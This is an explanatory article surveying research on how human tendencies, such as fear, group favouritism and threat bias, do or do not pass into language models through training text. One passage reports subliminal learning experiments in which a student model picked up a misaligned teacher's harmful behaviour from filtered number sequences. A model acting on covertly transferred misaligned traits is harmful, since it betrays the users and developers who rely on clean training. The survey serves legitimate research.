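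The spread of such behaviour seems to follow a pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often a trained behaviour appeared in the area of training with how often it appeared elsewhere. They found a relationship that is approximately

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained area)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and a and b are constants. Nearly the same line fitted models of different sizes from two families, Qwen and Llama. Shorter training reduced the spread, but mainly because the model also learned less of the intended behaviour. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers lowered b, so the behaviour stayed strong in the trained area and spread less.

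### The data processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what any of these methods can achieve. Let W be the state of the world, T the training text and M the finished model. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

This is the data processing inequality. It means that the model cannot contain more information about the world than its training text does.

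Suppose an island is equally likely to have venomous snakes or not, so there is one bit of uncertainty about them. The only text about the island is a sailor's report, and such reports are right nine times out of ten. The text then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the snakes. No amount of training on reports like this will make a model right about such islands more than nine times out of ten. If nothing in the text depends on the snakes, neither the text nor the model carries any information about them, and the model can only guess.

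The inequality assumes that the model gets all its information about the world from its training text, T. Most chatbots don't meet this assumption, because they also learn from pictures, people's ratings of their answers, or rewards for completing tasks. Developers can also build their own knowledge of the world into the program. The inequality still holds if T includes all of these sources, but it then no longer describes the limits of learning from text alone.

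It also allows for latent structure, because T represents all the documents together. The distances to Paris carried plenty of information about which city it was, though no single distance was enough to identify it. Writers are also part of the world, and their fears affect which words they choose, so text may carry a good deal of information about human fear that nobody meant to record.

### Why computation can still add something

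Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality, which seems to suggest that a model can only lose information as it processes text, leaves out much of what learning does. They describe three apparent paradoxes in standard information theory.

One puzzle is that a deterministic program cannot add information to its input, yet programs such as AlphaZero discover chess strategies that their programmers did not supply. Another is that the total information in a text should be the same regardless of reading order, but language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left. The last arises because, in theory, no model can predict data better than the process that generated it, so a learner that imitates the data should have no reason to learn anything that the process did not use.

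Finzi and colleagues illustrate the last paradox with a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. A model that can predict the name of the murderer just before the detective reveals it must have worked it out from the clues. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and then added the clues, so predicting the book can require an ability that writing it did not.

They attribute this to the standard theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could play out every possible game of chess, so it would learn nothing new from watching AlphaZero. Real learners can't do this, so it matters to them whether a useful pattern is already worked out or only implied.

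To measure what such a learner can extract, Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Take some data X and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to X within a time limit T (here T is a time and no longer the text). The best program P\* is the one that makes this sum smallest:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program, so it is small if the program predicts the data well. A longer program is better only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, |P\*|. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever still looks random to the learner.

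A long series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn. The sequence 010101... has little of either, while a large collection of English text has a lot of both. Finzi and colleagues estimate that text contains more epiplexity than the same amount of image data. In one set of small images, over 99 percent of the information was random detail.

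Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from the loss curve of a neural network, which shows how its prediction errors fall during training. They add up the distance between the curve and its final level:

|P\*| ≈ Σ (loss on each new example when the model first sees it − loss of the finished model on that example)

If the losses on four successive examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model has a loss of 2 on each, the estimate is the sum of the differences, 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on a trivial pattern it falls at once, so the total is small in both cases. The total is large when the model keeps improving for a long time. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate rests on a heuristic argument. They also used a stricter method, which usually gave values several times smaller but ranked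 datasets in a similar order.

### The Game of Life and AlphaZero

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows why a learner with limited computing power may need to learn more. The game has a grid of squares that are either on or off. A simple rule about neighbouring squares determines the next state of each square. Some arrangements stay still, some blink, and some, such as gliders, travel across the grid.

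An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid far into the future with a short program that applies the rule repeatedly. An observer without enough time for this has to learn about gliders instead, including how fast they move and what happens when they collide. That requires a much longer program, though nobody wrote its contents into the rule.

Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life fits their formal definition of this effect, but they found supporting evidence in a simpler system, a single row of cells that also changes by a fixed rule. As they gave their networks more computing power, estimated epiplexity rose, then dropped abruptly once a network had enough to apply the rule step by step.

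Something similar could happen with human writing. No language model can simulate a frightened person's brain neuron by neuron, but it may predict what that person writes better if it represents fear as a state that lasts for a while and affects many kinds of behaviour at once. The model would have learned a useful shortcut that no document describes. This is only an analogy, and epiplexity cannot confirm it, because it measures how much structure a model learns, not what that structure represents.

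AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, using the rules and a method of learning from games against itself, and became better than any human player. Its finished network takes up megabytes, far more than the rules do. But AlphaZero needed no further facts about the world, because the rules already determine which positions are winning. Computation turned what the rules implied into something the program could use during a game.

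Mathematics is like chess in this way. Finzi and colleagues note that mathematicians can derive new knowledge by reasoning from axioms, without outside information.

### Two worlds with the same text

Unlike the rules of chess, which settle everything about the game, text leaves some facts about the world open. Two worlds could contain identical texts and differ only in whether a snake in a valley no one has visited is venomous.

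If we train the same program on each world's text, with the same starting parameters and random choices, every prediction will be the same, so every adjustment to the parameters will be too. The two finished models will be identical and will give the same answer about the snake. More computing power will not help, since both models would use it in the same way.

The model could still answer correctly by reasoning that most snakes in the region are harmless and guessing that this one is too. But it would have made the same guess if the snake were venomous, so a correct answer would not mean that it had learned whether this snake is harmless.

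A second pair of worlds concerns instinct more directly. In one, children inherit a readiness to fear snakes, while in the other they learn the fear entirely from their parents. If people in both worlds wrote the same texts, a model trained on them could learn to describe the fear, and perhaps to imitate it, but it could not learn where the fear came from.

In reality, the texts would probably differ. Cook and Mineka published experiments on laboratory monkeys, which would presumably have behaved differently in a world without prepared learning, and one published experiment can be enough to tell two worlds apart. The argument therefore applies only to differences that have never affected anything people wrote. These are hard to identify in advance, especially since people sometimes describe sensory experiences well enough for a model to recover part of their structure.

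### What a single sentence leaves out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a different kind of limit, on how often a listener can recover what a speaker means from the words of one utterance. A shout of "Don't move!" may come from a hiker who has seen a snake or from a photographer, and a listener can't tell which from the words alone.

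Let X be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C its context. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once the listener has the words, written H(X|U), has two parts:

H(X|U) = H(X|U,C) + I(X;C|U)

H(X|U,C) is the ambiguity that would remain even if the listener knew the context. I(X;C|U) is what the context would add to the words. With n possible meanings, the probability p that a listener without the context picks the right one obeys

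p ≤ 1 − (H(X|U) − H₂(p)) / log(n − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The more uncertainty the words leave, the lower the ceiling, and representing the words differently cannot raise it.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on about 900,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and a fifth of the lines omitted one. According to the theorem, no method could identify the intended pronoun in more than about 93 percent of the lines. A simple method, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", reached 85 percent. Programs that used the internal activity of language models did not do considerably better, even when the models had also been trained on images.

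The title overstates the theorem. Context in this theorem includes the earlier conversation, which a language model normally receives as text. The bound therefore describes a listener, whether a model or a person, who has only one utterance. A reader of a novel usually knows from the previous page whether there is a snake. The theorem is relevant to what a model can work out from millions of connected documents only where the surrounding text also leaves out the circumstances that would settle the meaning.

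### A preference for owls, hidden in numbers

In April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which the training text, unlike in the examples so far, had no apparent relation to what the model learned. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises them. The researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy, the student, on those numbers. The student named that favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

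Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It also happened when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. A student could pick up harmful behaviour from numbers written by a misaligned teacher, even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that the filtering may have missed some meaningful clue. Cloud replies in the same article that even the model that produced the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a particular trait.

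Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that the teacher's have since moved by a small amount d. A table J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes, so the teacher's outputs have shifted by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to match these outputs, and the loss is the squared difference between them, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own movement, multiply the two together:

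dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the training examples. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's liking for owls. If the student starts with different parameters, its table J differs from the teacher's, so the result is no longer a square and can be negative. The theorem also covers only one step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the agreement lasts over many steps.

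Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training all the parameters of a small model.

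In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. Reversing this shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. They argue that the shift makes the model talk about cats and also slightly alters its choice of numbers in a way peculiar to that model. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers do not make it favour cats.

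*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher cannot show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. The student may name owls more often just because the concept is more readily available when it answers.

### Could human instincts pass into text this way?

The need for a shared starting model appears to rule out people passing their instincts to a model through hidden traces in their writing, as the teacher passed on its preference through the numbers. A brain and a language model never had the same parameters, and nothing in a brain corresponds to a particular parameter in a model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that imitating a person's words would also bring a model closer to that person's unexpressed reflexes. This is an inference from experiments on pairs of models,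 none of which tested human writers.

The shared start also matters less strictly than it first seemed. Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though much weaker, between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures. In one family of small models, 97 percent of students that came from the same model as their teacher beat every comparison student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites transfer between different models when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects, though the ordinary meaning of those answers could more easily carry the trait.

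These exceptions weaken the inference but don't reverse it. Even the most dissimilar models in Tang and colleagues' experiments were neural networks trained to predict text, and they have far more in common with each other than with a brain. In any case, a model could not learn from a fear that never affected anyone's choice of words, but most fears do affect what people write, and a model can learn from that without any hidden signal.

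## Which evolved human tendencies reach a model through text?

People tend to notice danger and dwell on it, and this affects what they write. If a dog growled at them on an otherwise uneventful walk, most people would mention the dog. Friends who retell the story may keep the dog and leave out the weather. A language model trained on many such stories lowers its loss by predicting growling dogs in them, even if most real walks involve none. It can learn this pattern without being afraid of anything.

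A slight preference for threatening details can have a large effect if many people pass a story on. Suppose each person who retells a story keeps 90 percent of the threatening details they heard and 70 percent of the neutral ones. After five retellings, 59 percent of the original threatening details remain, but only 17 percent of the neutral ones.

Some tendencies get into text without anyone meaning to express them. In *Cognitive causes of ‘like me’ race and gender biases in human language*, Brough, Harris and colleagues (2024) report four experiments in which people describing an event tended to mention people who resembled them before others, in both English and Chinese. This seems to happen because words for members of one's own group are easier to retrieve from memory.

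### A telephone game with ChatGPT

Psychologists study these preferences with transmission chains, in which one person retells a story to the next, who retells that version, and so on. They then track which details survive. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the material from five such experiments on people. They asked the model to shorten each story and told it that it could omit some information. They then had it shorten its own summary in the same way, twice more. They ran five chains per experiment and recorded which details remained.

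In each experiment, ChatGPT favoured the same kind of content as people had. The last column gives the estimated difference between the share it kept of one kind of detail and the share it kept of the other.

| Kept more often | Kept less often | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes, such as a wife cooking for a dinner party | Details that don't, such as the same wife going out for drinks | 6 |
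| Negative events, such as sitting next to a man with a nasty cold on a flight | Positive events, such as a move to business class | 12 |
| Social information, such as a student's affair with a professor | Other information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Threats, such as a running shoe whose straps can cause sprained ankles | Other facts about the shoe, such as that it may smell | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented creation myths, such as hairs that turn into spiders | Other details in the myths | 8 |

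The story about the flight also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively in its summaries, as people do when they retell stories.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield note that researchers usually explain the human preferences by evolution. Overlooking a threat, for example, tends to do more harm than overlooking a benefit. ChatGPT has no evolutionary history, so they attribute its preferences to its training text, which people with these preferences wrote and passed on. But ChatGPT also learned from people's ratings of its answers. If raters liked summaries that kept the warnings, some of its preference for information about threats may have come from those ratings.

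The largest gap, for threats, is also the hardest to interpret. The shoe experiment asked for statements that would help a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a warning about sprained ankles is probably the most useful one. A careful adviser with no tendency to dwell on danger would keep it too. Usefulness doesn't as easily explain the preference for the detail about a nasty cold over the one about a better seat, but that preference was much smaller.

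The model kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first summary on, whereas people remembered unstereotypical details better at the start of a chain and stereotypical ones better only later. Later research on people suggested that the preference for stereotypes comes from what they want to communicate, not from what they remember. ChatGPT has no separate stage of forgetting a story before it writes the summary, so similar results at the end of a chain don't mean that the same process produced them.

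### Longer chains and newer models

Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the five experiments on a newer model. The closest later study, *Lost Before Translation*, suggests that some human preferences may not survive in current chatbots. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling the model at each step to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. In one experiment, they wrote five versions of a social media post about a new job, from a flat announcement to an all-caps post about shaking and crying, and ran 100 chains for each.

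Another language model rated the emotional intensity of the posts from 1 to 7. The most intense version fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below the moderate version's 3.17. Ghafouri and Ferrara also report that morally charged negative emotions declined the most. Among people, by contrast, emotional content tends to spread better.

This doesn't contradict the 2023 experiments, which counted details but did not rate their tone. A calm sentence can still preserve a warning about sprained ankles. Chatbots may favor information about threats, as people do, but write about it without the excitement found in human writing. Nobody has tested both tendencies in the same chains.

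Ghafouri and Ferrara did find one pattern that resembles human judgment. They ran chains on texts that contained four arguments about a policy. They had classified two of the arguments as strong and two as weak, based largely on earlier research on what persuades people. After 100 steps, 25 percent of the strong arguments' key points remained, compared with 14 percent for the weak ones. When each argument was passed along on its own, the difference almost disappeared. In people, too, strong arguments have an advantage mainly when they compete with weak ones.

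Other human biases do not reach every model trained on human writing. People tend to believe a statement more after seeing it several times. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports a small effect of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but none in GPT-5-nano, which was slightly more sceptical of repeated content. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) also cites chains of models that showed a strong bias towards factual information, a bias that people do not share.

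### "We are" and "They are"

People also tend to favour their own group, even when experimenters form the groups by something as trivial as which of two abstract painters people prefer. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 language models for the same tendency. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning with "We are" and 1,000 beginning with "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

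Researchers could prompt 56 of the models with only the words "We are" or "They are". The odds that a sentence was positive were 93 percent higher if it began with "We are", and the odds that it was negative were 115 percent higher if it began with "They are". The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a third of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 49 percent of the "We are" sentences would be. Only four of the 56 models showed no favouritism towards "we", and six showed no hostility towards "they".

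Hu and colleagues then applied the same method to sentences from four collections of web text commonly used for pretraining. In that text, "We are" raised the odds of a positive sentence by 68 percent, and "They are" raised the odds of a negative one by 70 percent. Most of the 56 models did not differ significantly from this human average, as one would expect if they had learned the pattern from such text.

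But a model can write "we" without belonging to a group. One version of GPT-2 continued the sentence with "a group of talented young people", as a company or a club might on its website. Organisations praise themselves partly to attract customers and members, so some of the positive sentences probably reflect advertising more than loyalty. Their sentiment also can't show whether the model would treat a group's members better.

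*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that comes closer to this. The model decides which of two people receives a reward, first when one of them belongs to its assigned group and then when the other does. It counts as showing favouritism only if it chooses the member of its own group both times, which rules out a preference for one of the two people for some other reason. But the prompt has to assign the group, so the model may just be playing the part of a loyal member.

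### Whose tendencies does a model learn?

The people whose writing ends up in training data are not a representative sample of humanity. They can write, most have internet access, and some post far more than others. This matters especially for tendencies that depend on who is speaking, such as mentioning people like oneself first.

Suppose that 80 percent of writers belong to group A and 20 percent to group B, and that when they mention someone from each group, they put their own group first 70 percent of the time. The share of sentences that put A first is then

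0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Both groups have the same tendency, but a model that cannot identify who wrote a sentence would learn to put A first 62 percent of the time. The human habit of favouring one's own group would become a preference for the group that writes more. If the surrounding text shows which group the writer belongs to, the model could instead learn that writers favour their own group, and apply that habit to whichever writer it is imitating.

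Hu and colleagues showed that a model's group bias depends heavily on whose writing it learns from. They trained three families of models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Afterward, the odds of a sentence being positive were 361 percent higher if it began with "We are" than with "They are", up from 86 percent. The odds of it being negative were 550 percent higher if it began with "They are", up from 83 percent. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on the same posts without the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them", its bias fell to around its original level or below. The people who wrote the posts presumably inherited much the same readiness for group loyalty as everyone else, so the size of a model's bias is poor evidence of how strong the tendency is in human nature.

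Hu and colleagues studied only English and warn that other languages may differ. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports similar differences between "we" and "they" in Chinese models, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to English. But both languages have a great deal of online text, so these studies provide little evidence about people who write almost nothing online.

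### Which stage of training is responsible?

A bias in a chatbot could come from pretraining or from post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two with a method they call cross-tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, whose developers had post-trained them on different collections of instructions and answers. They trained each model separately on its own collection and on the other's, and repeated this three times with different random choices.

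They measured 32 biases by comparing the model's answers to pairs of prompts. In one pair, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74 percent. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is positive if mentioning 74 percent raises the model's answer, as it tends to with people. If the biases came from the instructions, models trained on the same instructions should have similar scores. If they came from pretraining, all versions of OLMo should have similar scores, and so should all versions of T5.

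The scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instructions. A standard measure of grouping, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for pretrained model, 0.028 for instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is weak, so the biases varied a good deal within each group. Other developers' versions of two more models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also grouped by pretrained model.

People tend to accept an argument as valid if they believe its conclusion. Pretraining and post-training may together shape whether a model shares this bias. Before post-training, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on one test of it, at 0.04 and −0.03. After each was trained on its own instructions, OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite of the human tendency, and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. Pretraining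 seems to have left a difference between the models that barely showed until post-training amplified it.

Both models learned from human writing, but only one ended up with the human bias, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining on human text is enough to give a model human biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which may partly explain the differences that Itzhak and colleagues attribute to pretraining. The result also concerns the overall pattern of 32 biases, many of which have no obvious connection with evolved fears or loyalties.

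Post-training can weaken a bias it didn't create. Hu and colleagues found less hostility towards "they" in models trained on instructions than in the corresponding base models, and less bias of both kinds in models trained on people's preferences. However, the preference-trained models needed a longer prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

### Teaching an agent to see patterns as people do

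Most of these experiments measure what a model writes. A tendency can also affect how quickly a learner picks things up, as with the monkeys that readily learned to fear snakes but not flowers. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language can pass on this kind of tendency.

The researchers used grids of 16 squares, each red or white. To find out which patterns people expect, they covered one square at a time and asked a participant what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant received the resulting grid with a different square covered. After many rounds, the grids contained patterns that people find natural, such as lines and shapes. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to predict covered squares in these grids, then used it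 to generate new grids that had similar statistics but did not come from human decisions.

A computer agent then played a game in which it uncovered squares one by one, receiving a reward for each red square and a penalty for each white one. An agent that has learned the grids' patterns can avoid most of the white squares. People did better on the human grids than on the machine-made ones, but the agent did better on the machine-made grids, even though it had trained only on human ones.

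The researchers then asked people to describe the grids in words. During training, the agent now had to predict a numerical representation of the hidden grid's description as well as choose squares. It now did better on the human grids and worse on the machine-made ones, as people do. When the descriptions came from a program that listed the position of each red square, the agent did not acquire the human pattern, although the lists contained all the information about the grid.

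The difference apparently came from the concepts that people used, such as "U shape", which summarise several squares at once. Kumar and colleagues got a similar result without human language by using short computer programs that also contained reusable concepts. The agent got worse where people do badly, which is stronger evidence of a human-like bias than better performance alone. But the experiment concerned simple visual patterns, which people can describe completely. It is some evidence that words can pass on a readiness to learn, but not that they can pass on a fear.

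A language model also does not automatically learn as people do. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes language as a store of human concepts, but suggests that a language model alone is not effective at inferring general rules from examples. The paper's method used people's judgments to adjust which rules the system considered likely.

### Are models more wary of snakes than of cars?

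Cars kill far more people than snakes do, but more people fear snakes. A model that learned about danger from accident statistics should rate cars as more dangerous than snakes, but one that learned from how people write about danger might do the reverse. There appears to be no published test of this on language models.

It would not be enough to ask a model which is more dangerous, because the model could look to the statistics it has read and answer "cars". The test should measure behaviour that does not invite such an answer, such as how often characters in its stories panic, or how many precautions it adds to a plan for a day out. For each of a few dozen dangers, researchers could then fit

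W = a + bD + cT + dE

W is how warily the model behaves, D is the number of deaths the danger causes, and T is how much anxiety the training text expresses when it mentions the danger. E is 1 for dangers that threatened human ancestors, such as snakes and heights, and 0 for modern ones. The constants a, b, c and d are estimated from the data. Existing tools could help to estimate T, such as the list of words and their associations with anxiety that *When are We Worried?* (2026) applied to large numbers of social media posts.

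If d is clearly positive when the researchers leave out T, the model is more wary of ancestral dangers than the number of deaths would explain. If d falls to about zero when they include T, the emotional tone of the text probably explains the difference. This would still be a correlation, so to test the cause, the researchers could train two small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without the passages in which people are frightened of snakes, but with facts about venom and bites left in. If only the first model were unusually wary of snakes, the wariness must have come from the frightened passages.

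Researchers could use the same pair of models to look for something like prepared learning. They would invent a legless animal and a vehicle, then train both models on equal numbers of injury reports about each. The model trained on ordinary text might become wary of the animal after fewer reports than it needed for the vehicle. If it did, and the other model learned about both equally fast, the first model would have acquired from frightened people's writing a readiness to learn that monkeys inherit genetically.

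## Which parts of human inheritance does text leave out?

Frightened people leave traces of their fear in what they write, but each generation also hands down a great deal without writing it down. Some of it is passed on through genes, and children acquire much of the rest by growing up in a human body among other people. The table lists five channels of inheritance and the traces each leaves in online text.

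| Channel | Example | Trace in online text |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | A newborn's sucking reflex | Biology articles, parents' accounts, the published genome |
| Bodily development | A toddler's sense of balance | Charts of when children start to walk, but little about how balancing feels |
| Practice and apprenticeship | Knowing by touch when dough is ready | Recipes, rules of thumb, accounts of failed loaves |
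| Speech and gesture | A parent's gasp when a child nears a ledge | Transcripts and novels, mostly without the tone or the face |
| Writing | A law, a recipe, a ghost story | The text itself, if someone has put it online |

Children can learn about danger from a face alone. In 1985, James Sorce and colleagues placed one-year-olds at the edge of a glass-covered drop of about 30 centimetres, with their mothers on the far side. Fourteen of 19 children crossed the glass when their mothers smiled, but none of 17 crossed when their mothers looked frightened. Nobody spoke, so a transcript of the experiment would not include the mothers' warning.

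*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) lists what a transcript removes from a conversation, including gesture, tone and the speakers' shared situation. It suggests that a model might therefore take "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, but a current model would probably recognise the phrase because it is a stock threat in fiction. A better example is "come here", which can be a threat or an invitation depending on the voice, and a transcript often doesn't show which. Models that also learn from sound and video can recover some of the missing information.

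### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. People recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. His best-known example, from a book of 1958, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, which makes the bicycle follow a curve and pushes it upright again. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the radius r of the curve that balances the rider is given by

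1/r = g tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who leans 5 degrees at 18 kilometres per hour needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and at half that speed about 7 metres. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and Polanyi pointed out that learning the rule doesn't teach anyone to ride. A language model can state the formula and work out the radius, but that gives it none of the cyclist's skill.

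Some tacit knowledge can be written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Some of what they learned this way, such as how short certain wires had to be, could have gone into an article, but the builders hadn't realised that it mattered. More careful writing would pass on a detail like that, but not the ability to balance, which depends on a nervous system adjusting muscles in response to what it senses. A flinch is more like balancing. Neuroscientists have described in detail how mice escape from a looming disc, but nobody acquires the reflex by reading their papers.

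People also leave out things they could easily say. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. People breathe about 20,000 times a day and murder is rare, yet Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" more often than "breathed" in a very large collection of web text. A model that judged how often events happen by how often words appear would badly misjudge both. It can correct some of these errors because biology textbooks state that people breathe all the time.

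Reporting bias probably also affects how fear appears in text. People write about the night they panicked, but rarely about the hundreds of times they stepped back from a kerb or tested a hot cup with a fingertip. A model's training text therefore contains much more about intense fear than about the ordinary caution that keeps people safe most of the time.

### How models rate the bodily side of words

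Researchers have measured some of what text leaves out by asking models and people the same questions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 English words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with ratings from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some questions were about emotion or abstract qualities, such as how good or exciting a thing is. Others were about how much people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

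The correlations below compare how the two OpenAI models ranked words with how people ranked them in the surveys. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. Some of the numbers appear in an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

| Feature of the word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
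| How exciting or calming it is | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it by moving a foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the emotional and abstract features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for emotional and abstract features, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these sensory and motor results came from GPT-4. According to the earlier version of the paper, they included interoception, or sensations inside the body. GPT-4 could thus predict which words people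 associate with these sensations about as well as another person could, but the other three models fell far short.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models gave more human-like ratings. But GPT-4o rated words as more closely connected with hearing, touch and interoception than people did.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text. They found that the models trained on images improved most on features that people associate with sight. How visual a feature was explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 percent in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because pictures show the shapes and surfaces of things that people handle. This evidence is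 weaker than an experiment on two models that differ only in whether they have seen images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, many of which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe which muscles they use, or the meaning of movement words may depend more on having a body. If the first is correct, better descriptions should help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites some evidence for this, a study in which further training on some of the human ratings considerably improved a model's other ratings. But such training could teach a model how people rate the word "kick" without teaching it how to kick. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, suggest that systems with bodies may need a "praxicon", a store of movements and the sensations that go with them, as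 well as a lexicon.

### What models mention when nobody asks about the body

Ratings show what a model can say about a bodily state when asked about it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied whether models mention such states without being asked about them. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting and a feeling of awe, as well as a more abstract idea such as creativity.

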